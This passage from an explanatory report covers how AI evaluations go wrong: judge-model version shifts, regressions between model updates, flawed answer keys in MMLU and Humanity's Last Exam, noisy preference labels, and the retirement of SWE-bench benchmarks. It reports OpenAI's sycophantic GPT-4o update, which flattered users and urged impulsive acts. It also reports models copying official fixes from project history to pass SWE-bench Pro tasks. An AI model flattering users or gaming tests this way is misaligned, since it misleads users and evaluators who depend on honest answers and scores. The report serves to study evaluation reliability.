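A uniform shift is easy to correct, but a replacement can also change the order of the answers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied AI judges, which are general language models that developers ask to score work. They replaced three judges with newer versions from the same families and had the old and new versions score the same research proposals. For a user who kept the top 30% of proposals, the replacements would have changed 37%, 39% and 59% of the selection. In the last case, the new judge gave 93% of the proposals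 the same score, even though it wrote specific comments on each one.

Zhang and Yang recommend converting the old scores if only the scale has shifted, rescoring the old items if their order has changed, and not using the new judge if it no longer separates good work from bad. They estimate that a developer can identify which problem it has from about 200 test scores on items of known quality. The same problems could arise with trained reward models, which Zhang and Yang did not measure.

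A newer judge is not always better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared successive judges in two families and found that only one step clearly improved accuracy, from a very small model to a somewhat larger one. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that changing the judge on the Arena-Hard benchmark moved a model's result by up to four points, while rerunning the same judge moved it by 0.5 to 1.2 points. If a developer changes its judge between two tests, a three-point improvement may come entirely from that change.

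Even a clear improvement on average usually makes some answers worse. A negative flip is an item that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. The negative flip rate is

items the old version got right and the new one gets wrong ÷ items the old version got right.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) measured this for five updates to openly available language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the results on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

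| Update | MMLU-Pro: change in accuracy (points) | MMLU-Pro: negative flip rate | GSM8K: change in accuracy (points) | GSM8K: negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1 | 29.3% | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | +4.8 | 8.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | +12.7 | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | +9.2 | 4.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | +35.6 | 4.9% |

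The older Qwen 2.5 model answered 1,245 of 3,000 exam questions correctly, and its successor got 365 of those wrong. The successor still scored higher because it correctly answered about 430 questions that the older model had missed. The gain in accuracy is a poor guide to how many correct answers become wrong. Gemma's score on the exam rose by 14 points, yet the new version missed a quarter of the questions that the old one had answered correctly.

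Some of these flips are luck, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different attempts. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each of 2,000 exam questions ten times. Between Llama 3 and 3.1, a quarter of the changes detected by a single attempt were within the range of chance, but single attempts also missed 42% of the questions on which performance reliably changed. Performance reliably fell on about 10% of all questions in that update and about 13% in the update from Qwen 2.5 to 3, though a further check could not rule out chance for the Qwen figure. Both new models improved on average, but the Llama model did worse in physics and the Qwen model did worse in law.

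These figures describe language models answering questions. For a reward model, a negative flip is a pair of answers that the old version ranked correctly and the new one ranks wrongly. Suppose accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, with a negative flip rate of 5%. The new version then misranks 5% of the pairs that the old one ranked correctly, or 4% of all pairs. If those pairs are concentrated in one subject, such as medical questions, training with the new version will make the language model worse in that subject while its average improves.

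A developer could keep the old version for the items where the new one is likely to fail, much as a court leaves some past judgments standing after it overrules a precedent. In three cases, Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old language model. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points in one case, but did not change in another and fell by 0.3 points in the third, because the old model got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly.

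### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company thinks went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favor agreeable answers. It also included changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

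A small change in how the reward signals are weighted can reverse which answer training reinforces. In a hypothetical example, an honest answer beats a flattering one by 1 point on the primary signal but loses by 3 points on user ratings. If the primary signal has a weight of 80% and the ratings 20%, the honest answer wins by 0.2 points. If the ratings' weight rises to 30%, the flattering answer wins by 0.2 points, and training starts to reinforce it instead.

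Before the release, the new model's results on OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company released the model because the users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong. The users' reactions were weak evidence because the model had been trained partly on the same kind of reaction.

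The update reached all users on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over problems with behavior or personality, even when other measurements look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

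OpenAI offered this explanation as an early assessment and did not report an experiment that separated the effects of the changes. The user ratings may therefore be less to blame than people usually think. OpenAI could undo its mistake within days because it had kept the old model and few people had yet built anything on the new one. A court that regrets an overruling, by contrast, has to wait for another case, and by then people may have changed their plans to suit the new rule.

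### When a replacement is worth its cost

In the formula for overruling, L is a constant yearly loss. For a reward model, the loss per training step rises with the number of steps since the last refresh. Suppose it rises in a straight line, so that the loss at step t is a × t, and each reward model costs K to build and introduce. If a developer trains for T steps and divides them evenly among n reward models, the total cost is

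aT² ÷ (2n) + nK.

This is lowest when each reward model is used for about √(2K ÷ a) steps. With the invented values a = 0.002 and K = 40, that is 200 steps.

| Reward models used over 600 steps | Loss from errors | Cost of the reward models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| 2 | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| 3 | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| 4 | 90 | 160 | 250 |

For a run of only 200 steps, the total is 80 with one reward model and 100 with two, so the developer should keep the first one despite its flaws. The sensible interval between refreshes also depends on K, which includes new labels, computing time, new thresholds and the harm from negative flips. If K falls to a quarter of its value, the developer should refresh twice as often. If each new reward model has fewer errors to exploit, as in the later rounds of Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the value of a falls and the intervals should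 lengthen.

The calculation assumes that every replacement is sound, but OpenAI's update was not. Such problems seem easy to miss, since the two equally accurate reward models had opposite faults. A developer can reduce this risk by forecasting the effects of a change, testing for faults that the old reward model had limited, and keeping the old version ready to restore.

When a developer uses a reward model only to measure answers and never trains against it, its errors stay roughly the same unless the answers change for other reasons. Keeping it unchanged also makes this year's scores comparable with last year's. In their experiments, Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained against the edited reward models but also scored every run with the original, which none of those runs trained against.

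## Correcting labels and answer keys

A fixed answer key keeps scores comparable, but its errors affect the scores every time someone runs the test. A reward model likewise learns the errors in its labels. To correct them, a developer has to find the wrong labels and work out whether one person made a mistake or everyone followed a bad guideline.

### How labels go wrong

Some wrong labels are plain mistakes. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that was long a standard test of language models. In one of its logic questions, the answer key counts "(F and L) and not C" as correct and "F and L and not C" as wrong, although the brackets make no more difference than they do in (2 + 3) + 4. Gema, Leang and colleagues could not find the cause of this error, but they traced some chemistry errors to faulty copying, which had turned part of a question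 into its first answer option (*Are We Done with MMLU?*, 2024).

Other questions have no clear answer. One econometrics question in MMLU refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include, and the law questions assume American law without mentioning it. Checking also takes time. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by experts, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) did not expect reviewers to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

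A grader's standard can also shift during grading. In *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (2024), 28 people graded two batches of student programs, with one program appearing in both. On average, the two marks each grader gave it were one to two grades apart, though 24 of the 28 said afterwards that they had graded consistently.

People who grade AI outputs often discover what they want only by grading, which *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls criteria drift. Participants in that study needed criteria to judge outputs, but had to see bad outputs to work out the criteria. Two of them first wanted every entity in an answer to be a proper noun, but after seeing what the model produced, they accepted answers in which most were. In a study reported in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), participants also added criteria about formatting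 and readability after seeing some outputs. The paper leaves open whether such changes are improvements or only reactions to the outputs at hand. Either way, the first labels in a batch may follow a different standard from the last, so a developer has good reason to recheck the earliest ones.

Written criteria don't fully prevent this. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns that a criterion's meaning can shift during training while its text stays the same, for instance because the model learns to satisfy the wording but not the intention. The survey proposes periodically rescoring a fixed set of answers and measuring how closely the new scores follow the original ones. This resembles giving graders the same program twice, but the measure is still untested.

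### Why the same errors matter more as models improve

In the 2024 audit of MMLU, 14 experts checked 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject. Gema and colleagues estimated from these that 6.49% of the whole exam is flawed, counting unclear questions as well as wrong answers in the key. Virology was the worst subject, with flaws in 57 of the 100 questions. When they left out the flawed virology questions, one version of Llama 3.1 rose from 16th place to joint first, though it had trailed the leader by only about three points.

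Suppose a model fails every flawed question. Those questions then make up this share of all its failures:

error rate ÷ (1 − score)

A model that scores 60% fails 40 of every 100 questions, and about 6.5 of those 40, or 16%, are flawed. A model that scores 90% fails 10, including the same 6.5, so about 65% of its failures are on flawed questions.

| Score | Flawed questions as a share of failures, if the model fails all of them | If it matches the key on a quarter of them |
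|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16% | 12% |
| 80% | 32% | 24% |
| 90% | 65% | 49% |
| 93% | 93% | 70% |

In the formula for overruling, L therefore grows as models improve, even if the key has no new errors. A key that was good enough to separate weak models may be nearly useless for comparing strong ones, because most of the points strong models still miss are on questions where the key is wrong.

The last column of the table allows for lucky guesses among four options, but models can do better than guessing on flawed questions. In professional law and formal logic, Gema and colleagues found that some models scored at least as well on the flawed questions as on the sound ones. They suspected that the models had memorized the exam, including its mistakes, during training. Some of the unclear questions may also have been clear enough to answer. The first column is therefore an upper limit.

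A direct way to find what share of failures are the model's own errors is to examine them one by one. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts sorted apparent failures into wrong answers by the model, correct answers that the grading software rejected, and defective questions or reference solutions. The software often failed to recognize a correct formula written in an equivalent form. However, an audit of failures can only raise scores, because it misses wrong answers that the grader accepted.

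### Rechecking Humanity's Last Exam

Phan and colleagues, who created HLE, were the first to raise doubts about its answer key. They reported that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers and about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health, and that the figure rose to 25% if one dissenter was enough to count an answer as disputed. In 2025 the research organization FutureHouse used people and AI to check the chemistry and biology answers against published literature. It estimated that about 29% were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, and released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted. The figures differ partly because FutureHouse counted misleading answers as well as wrong ones, while Phan and colleagues counted answers that experts disputed, and a single dissenting expert may be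 mistaken.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in two stages. In the first, outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution, and several AI models tried each question eight times, mainly to expose suspicious cases. A second group of experts then made the decision, keeping 668 questions unchanged.

In the second stage, two teams of experts independently repaired the questions that seemed fixable, without changing what each was meant to test. AI models suggested further repairs and checked the results, and another expert chose one repair or combined several into the final version. This produced 1,143 repaired questions. For example, the answer to one medical question had named the wrong part of the brainstem as the site of damage causing complete paralysis of the nerve that moves the eye. The experts changed the answer to the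 midbrain. The other 689 questions remain in dispute, each with a note on the kind of expertise that might settle it.

Zhai and colleagues then tested models five times on each text-only question. Calibration error measures the gap between the confidence a model reports and how often it is right. A model that reports 90% confidence but is right 60% of the time is badly calibrated. The repaired questions in the table are those whose wording or answer changed.

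| Model | Accuracy, all questions (%) | Calibration error, all questions | Accuracy, repaired questions (%) | Calibration error, repaired questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 → 48.2 | 56 → 49 | 19.0 → 48.9 | 74 → 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 → 46.8 | 40 → 32 | 20.0 → 50.2 | 59 → 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 → 43.3 | 45 → 36 | 14.4 → 52.5 | 63 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 → 38.8 | 55 → 46 | 14.2 → 48.2 | 70 → 39 |
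| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 → 38.2 | 66 → 57 | 14.2 → 48.5 | 79 → 44 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 → 36.4 | 56 → 46 | 7.9 → 47.5 | 70 → 28 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 → 29.0 | 73 → 63 | 8.3 → 43.1 | 83 → 47 |

The corrections raised every score by 8 to 12 points but did not change the models' order, except to break one tie. A buyer looking for the best model would have chosen the same one with either key, but a researcher using the old key would have underestimated what the models could do and misjudged the gaps between them. For example, GPT-5.2 trailed Gemini by about 7 points with the old key and 5 with the new one.

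The improvement in calibration is weaker evidence than it looks. These models were mostly overconfident, so anything that raised their accuracy would have brought it closer to their confidence, and calibration error fell by about as much as accuracy rose. The models' average confidence on the questions with faulty wording rose by 2 to 11 points after the repairs. This is stronger evidence, because it suggests that the new wording was clearer.

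The repairs also risk circularity, because the AI models used in them saw earlier models' answers. If a repair favored the answers models tend to give, scores would rise even where the old key was right. Zhai and colleagues left the final decisions to experts and treated agreement among models as a warning sign at most. They also work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max's score rose less than the scores of four of the other six models.

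They kept a question only if they had positive evidence that it was sound, because they thought a flawed question did more harm than the loss of a good one. Under stare decisis, by contrast, a precedent stands until someone shows a special reason to overrule it. Their rule makes sense for a test with thousands of questions, where losing one matters little. But dropping questions can also distort the measurement, though they suggest it mainly reduces coverage. Among the questions that failed the first stage, reviewers could not determine whether the answer was right for about two-thirds to three-quarters of those in physics, engineering and the humanities, but they usually could in mathematics and biology. A test limited to questions with settled answers would shift toward mathematics and biology and could favor models that are good at them.

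### Relabeling preference data

Preference labels often have no correct answer to restore. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports doubtful labels in preference data from both people and AI models. These labels are more common where a prompt is ambiguous, and reward models tend to memorize them.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) measures the damage from bad labels by replacing labels at random. A reward model trained on the original labels ranked 84.3% of answer pairs correctly on RewardBench, a standard test. Accuracy was still 75.7% with half the labels replaced, but fell to 53.2%, close to chance, with all of them replaced. A reward model can tolerate many random mistakes because they weaken the training signal without consistently favoring one kind of answer. A guideline that wrongly favors long answers could produce thousands of labels with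 the same bias, and this experiment does not show how much harm they would do.

Developers can remove a suspect label or reverse it. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 methods of cleaning preference data on four public datasets. They trained language models mainly by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from labeled pairs without a separate reward model, so their results show the effect on the final model, not on reward models. The method that did best overall treated a label as suspect if more than half of six existing reward models disagreed with it. The table gives the average score that a seventh reward model assigned to the trained models' answers.

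| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspect pairs removed | Suspect labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.0 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.3 | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 5.5 |

Removing the pairs helped on all four datasets, while reversing their labels hurt on three. To find out why, Yeh and Li examined 50 suspect pairs from HelpSteer2. Many began with a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no information about the products. The answers were generic or invented, so neither label would have taught the model anything useful. Some of the other labels were already correct. When both answers are harmful, a single AI judge still has to pick one, but six voters tend to split, which makes the pair more likely to be removed.

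The voters and the final measure were all reward models, so they may share preferences that people do not. GPT-4o, acting as a separate judge, rated the answers after removal as better or equal in 65% to 77% of comparisons. That figure includes ties, so it overstates how often the answers improved.

A gentler method leaves most labels alone and reduces or reverses the influence of the rest. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives full weight to every comparison where the model's preference matches the label and adjusts only the others. When researchers deliberately reversed 10% to 30% of the labels, a judge preferred the model trained this way to one trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels. The reversed labels were known to be wrong, but in real data a label that contradicts the model may record a mistake or a minority's sincere preference. When the two answers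 are close in quality, one label per comparison is not enough to tell which. A developer who removes every label that most judges reject will get more consistent data, but may also lose labels from people who disagreed for good reason.

### Patching a few labels or relabeling everything

The cause of the errors matters more to this choice than their number. In a hypothetical example, a developer has 10,000 labels. Software that looks for labels inconsistent with the rest flags 1,000, of which 400 are wrong. People who relabel answers get 3% of them wrong.

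| Cause of the errors | Wrong labels at the start | After rechecking the 1,000 suspects | After relabeling all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered slips | 500 | 130 | 300 |
| A mistaken guideline | 3,000 | 2,630 | 300 |

If the errors are scattered mistakes, relabeling everything costs ten times as much as correcting only the labels that look suspicious. It also leaves more errors, because the new labelers get some labels wrong that were right before. Correcting only suspicious labels barely helps if a faulty guideline caused the errors, because the wrong labels agree with one another and so don't look suspicious.

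Sometimes the developer can correct the rule and have a computer redo the labels. A program generates the reference answers for the RuleArena Tax benchmark. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) found that this program ignored an instruction not to let one line of the tax form fall below zero. Restoring that step changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. Someone checking answers one at a time might have corrected a few of the 27 and missed the rest.

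The court in *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation* discards precedents only when a new decision conflicts with them, and then as few as it can. Treating labels the same way can leave most of a bad guideline in place. Suppose old labelers accepted a medical answer of 300 words and rejected answers of 350, 400, 450 and 550 words as too long. A new guideline allows 500 words, and a labeler accepts an answer of 375. The developer has to discard the label on the 350-word answer, but the other rejections still fit a limit just above 375. A reward model that puts the limit midway between the longest accepted answer and the shortest rejected one would set it at about 388 words.

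The result depends heavily on which new case comes first. If the labeler had started with a 490-word answer, three old labels would have been removed at once and the limit would have been 520. The paper proves a more general version of this for rules that draw a straight boundary through cases with d measured features. A litigant who can bring any imaginable case needs at most 2d + 1 cases, or 21 for ten features, to remove the obstructive precedents and establish any rule that the court's own views make attainable. Unlike a court, a developer can write the test cases itself, so a few new labels close to the new boundary may achieve much of what relabeling everything would. But a large reward model is far more complicated than a straight boundary, so the developer would still have to check the result.

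Consistency is also a poor test of whether labels are right. The model assumes that every ruling faithfully applies some earlier court's rule. Real labels include slips, and in a large dataset some of them will nearly always conflict, so the condition for discarding labels would almost always be met. A conflict also does not show which label is wrong. In another benchmark examined in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, the answer key treats $8,200 of a debtor's property as protected but reports a lower maximum elsewhere, and the auditors could not tell from this conflict which amount was legally correct.

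The paper acknowledges that it leaves out the reasons courts give. A written guideline supplies such reasons for labels, so reviewers can use it to find every label that depended on a rejected idea, including those that don't conflict with any other label. The model also leaves out reliance. It spares old rulings regardless of how much depends on each one, so it may discard a label behind hundreds of published scores and keep one that nobody has used.

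### What happens to the old scores

Researchers can regrade saved answers if only the answer key changes, but the models have to answer a question again if its wording changes. Even regrading can go wrong. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) reports a case of this in τ²-bench, which tests AI agents on simulated customer service.

The benchmark's maintainers announced a correction to the grading of banking tasks and published the scores from before and after it. No pass became a failure in the results that Liu regraded, but the correction reversed the order of 4 of the 136 pairs among 17 entries and moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. New criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks changed 77 of 800 results, raising some and lowering others. In a third case, the regrading software misread four files of telephone-support tasks and cut their scores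 by 59 to 82 points without reporting an error.

People who audit benchmarks make similar mistakes. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) lists the failures its researchers found in their own work, including changes to the format of multiple-choice questions that never appeared in the prompts being tested. Liu recommends recording which version of the grader produced each score and publishing a before-and-after table with every correction. Readers can then see what changed and notice an implausible result, such as an 82-point drop.

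Scores may stay in circulation even after they are known to be wrong. On another public leaderboard, a general-purpose agent seemed to trail a specialized one by 13 points on airline tasks because the software had graded only about half of the general agent's attempts and recorded the rest as failures. The gap disappeared when Liu graded all the attempts. The maintainers confirmed the error within five weeks and added a warning beside the scores, but left the archived numbers unchanged.

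## Retiring and replacing benchmarks

Correcting an answer key makes sense when most of a benchmark is sound. If flaws are common, or models have already seen the answers, users may do better to replace the benchmark. Developers of AI coding tests have repeatedly replaced benchmarks since 2024, and the new ones have sometimes had the same faults.

### From SWE-bench to SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether an AI model can fix problems in real software. Its tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report problems with it. Anyone can propose a fix by submitting a change to the code, called a pull request, often with tests that check the change. If the project's maintainers accept the change, they merge it.

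SWE-bench uses merged pull requests from 12 Python projects. A model receives the problem report and the code as it stood before the fix, then writes its own fix without seeing the tests. It succeeds if its code passes both the tests that came with the original fix and older tests that check whether anything else has broken.

Such tests can be a poor way to grade a model's answers because programmers write them to check one particular fix. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that the software ignored one of its settings. The pull request added a warning that the setting did nothing and would be removed. Its test requires the exact wording of that warning, which the programmers had agreed on in a discussion that the model never sees.

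OpenAI had 93 programmers check 1,699 of the tasks, with three people reviewing each one. It discarded any task in which at least one reviewer found a serious flaw, which removed 68.3% of them. In August 2024 it released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified, to replace the original. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original to 33.2% on the new set. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as would be expected if many of the discarded tasks had been impossible. OpenAI warned at the time that models had probably seen some of the tasks in training, because the tasks came from public web pages.

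### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Developers soon began reporting SWE-bench Verified scores with each leading model they released. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. On 23 February 2026, the company announced that 59.4% of these tasks were flawed and that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) sorts the flaws into three groups. The task counts in the table are calculated from its percentages.

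| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 35.5% | 49 | The tests call a function by a name that the problem report never mentions |
| Tests too wide | 18.8% | 26 | The original pull request fixed three problems and the tests check all three, but the task describes only one |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 | |

About 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, were flawed. That is a minimum, because the audit did not cover the 362 easier tasks. The best model scored 80.9%, failing about 95 tasks. A model that solved every sound task and failed all 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%, so there was little room left for real progress.

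However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 flawed tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. If the best model also solved 31 of the 82, then flawed tasks caused 51 of its failures, or slightly more than half.

Contamination could explain how a model passes a nearly impossible test. One task came from Django, a tool for building websites, and its tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task never clearly asked for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1 or 4.2. A test that is too narrow therefore favors a model trained on the original fix over one that has only the problem report.

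To look for more contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task over 15 turns. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 described one fix, including the exact condition it added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and its fix when given only the task's ID. These examples show that all three models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this had raised scores, because OpenAI published its most striking cases and gave no total.

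An earlier review by Brand and Denain (2025), *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, was more favorable. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve and judged 14 invalid. They estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was flawed, or 25 to 50 tasks, and rated the risk of contamination as high. OpenAI examined more than three times as many tasks, with more reviewers for each. But part of the gap may come from judgment, since reviewers can disagree about how much a programmer should infer from the surrounding code.

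The benchmark also passed some work that it should have failed. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review AI-written fixes that had passed the tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected many of them. The three projects account for only 95 of the 500 tasks.

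### SWE-bench Pro and its retraction

When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI called SWE-bench Pro "not perfect" but had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in it than in Verified. In the announcement, OpenAI did not mention any audit of the new benchmark's tests, although its tasks, like Verified's, came from the history of existing software projects.

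Warnings about SWE-Bench Pro followed within months. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, adopted the benchmark for its public dashboard in spring 2026 and found that models could look up the official fix online or in the project's history, which was included in the test environment and could contain it. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes hiding the history and blocking access to GitHub, and it cautions that models might still be able to find answers in the same ways in the official copies of the benchmark.

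In May the startup Datacurve published a more damaging audit. It drew 30 tasks at random, had ten model configurations attempt each one three times, and used an AI judge to decide whether each fix worked. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, SWE-bench Pro graded about a third of the attempts incorrectly. It rejected correct fixes 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 each copied the official fix from the project's history in more than 12% of their attempts, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did.

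Datacurve had a commercial reason to find fault, because it was launching a competing benchmark, DeepSWE. Datacurve's sample was also small, and an AI judge can be wrong too. But OpenAI reached a similar conclusion on 8 July 2026 (The Stack, *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*) and retracted its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

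Its software had flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

As before, some tests required details of the original fix or checked for things the task had not asked for. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a task whose description called for one space where the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. Other descriptions pointed models toward the wrong behavior. Some tests checked too little and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by AI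 agents.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The higher score means the top model solved about 587 tasks, but the benchmark had only 531 sound tasks by the agents' count and 482 by the engineers'. The model must therefore have passed at least 56 broken tasks, and perhaps more than 100. It may have benefited from lenient tests, inferred some unstated requirements, remembered fixes from training or looked them up. OpenAI did not report how much each contributed, so nobody can correct the score by subtracting the broken tasks.

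### What changed when the test changed

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had included a version of SWE-bench Pro in its Coding Agent Index, an average of several coding tests. In mid-June, three weeks before OpenAI's retraction, the company replaced that test with DeepSWE because some models had been copying solutions. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points on the index. It overtook Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, at 73, but Claude Code running a newer model, Fable 5, took first place with 77.

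None of these models had changed. Codex had scored only 31 on the SWE-bench Pro component. If the index weighted its three tests equally then, as it does now, a rise of 11 points means Codex scored about 33 points higher on DeepSWE. A company using the index to choose a coding agent could have made a different choice in June than in May.

The newer test has much larger tasks as well as better grading. DeepSWE has 113 tasks written from scratch, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that DeepSWE's graders check what the software does without requiring a particular way of writing it. VentureBeat reports that the reference solutions add 668 lines of code on average, compared with 120 for SWE-bench Pro. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE. Some of that drop may reflect lenient grading on the old test, and some may only reflect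 a small model's inability to handle large tasks.

DeepSWE stayed in Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index for about four months. By November 2026, the index combined three other tests, which the *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes.

| Test | Tasks | What the AI agent does | How it is graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 132 | Changes the code of real open-source projects | On whether a maintainer would merge the change |
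| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 66 | Carries out technical work by typing commands | By automatic tests of the result |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA | 124 | Answers questions about how a body of code works | By an AI judge with a list of criteria |

Scoring now includes checks for cheating. On the first two tests, an agent that looks up the official solution gets zero for that attempt.

### A procedure for deprecation

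OpenAI made both announcements without notice and on its own authority. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, propose a more formal procedure. They list seven reasons for deprecating a benchmark:

- Saturation: the best scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate strong models.
- Contamination: models have memorized some of the tasks.
- Statistical bias: the mix of answers is so unbalanced that a model can score well without the skill, for instance by always giving the most common answer.
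- Annotation errors: too many labels or answers are wrong.
- Task obsolescence: nobody needs to measure the skill any longer.
- Invalidated assumptions: the test simplifies real work in a way that no longer makes sense. One test asks a model to find a single fact in a long text, whereas users often need several facts combined.
- Semantic drift: the meaning of the task or its labels has changed over time.

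San Joaquin and colleagues compare these criteria to case law. They set no thresholds and want the criteria to guide judgment and develop as people apply them. The drawback, as with the U.S. Supreme Court's factors for overruling, is that two people can accept the whole list and still disagree about whether 16% of tasks is too many. By February 2026, SWE-bench Verified met at least two of the criteria, contamination and annotation errors, and was close to saturation.

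Deprecation can be full or partial. Partial deprecation removes or repairs the bad tasks and keeps the others, so it is more like distinguishing a precedent than overruling it (the comparison is this report's own). San Joaquin and colleagues think partial deprecation suits contamination, bias, and small numbers of label errors. An obsolete task or a mistaken assumption usually calls for full deprecation.

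Retiring only the 82 flawed tasks would not have kept SWE-bench Verified useful for comparing the best models. The top model would have scored about 97% on the remaining 418 tasks if it had failed all 82, or about 89% if it had solved 31 of them. Either way, the benchmark would have been nearly saturated, and contamination would have remained in the tasks that were left.

The people responsible for a benchmark should assess it regularly. If they decide to deprecate it, they should publish a report that gives their reasons and evidence, lists the affected parts, sets a timetable, names an alternative if there is one, and explains how to read past results. They should then announce the decision where they first published the benchmark and contact users whose evaluations the decision may invalidate.

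Someone else has to act when a benchmark's creators have moved on or run out of money. San Joaquin and colleagues would let government agencies or industry panels publish lists of deprecated benchmarks, provided the creators can appeal. An appeal needs at least a contact person, a deadline for an answer and the option of proposing partial deprecation instead. In one hypothetical case, a safety institute urgently deprecates a test of whether models can help make controlled chemicals. The creators appeal and add the data the institute asks for, and the institute then directs users to the improved version.

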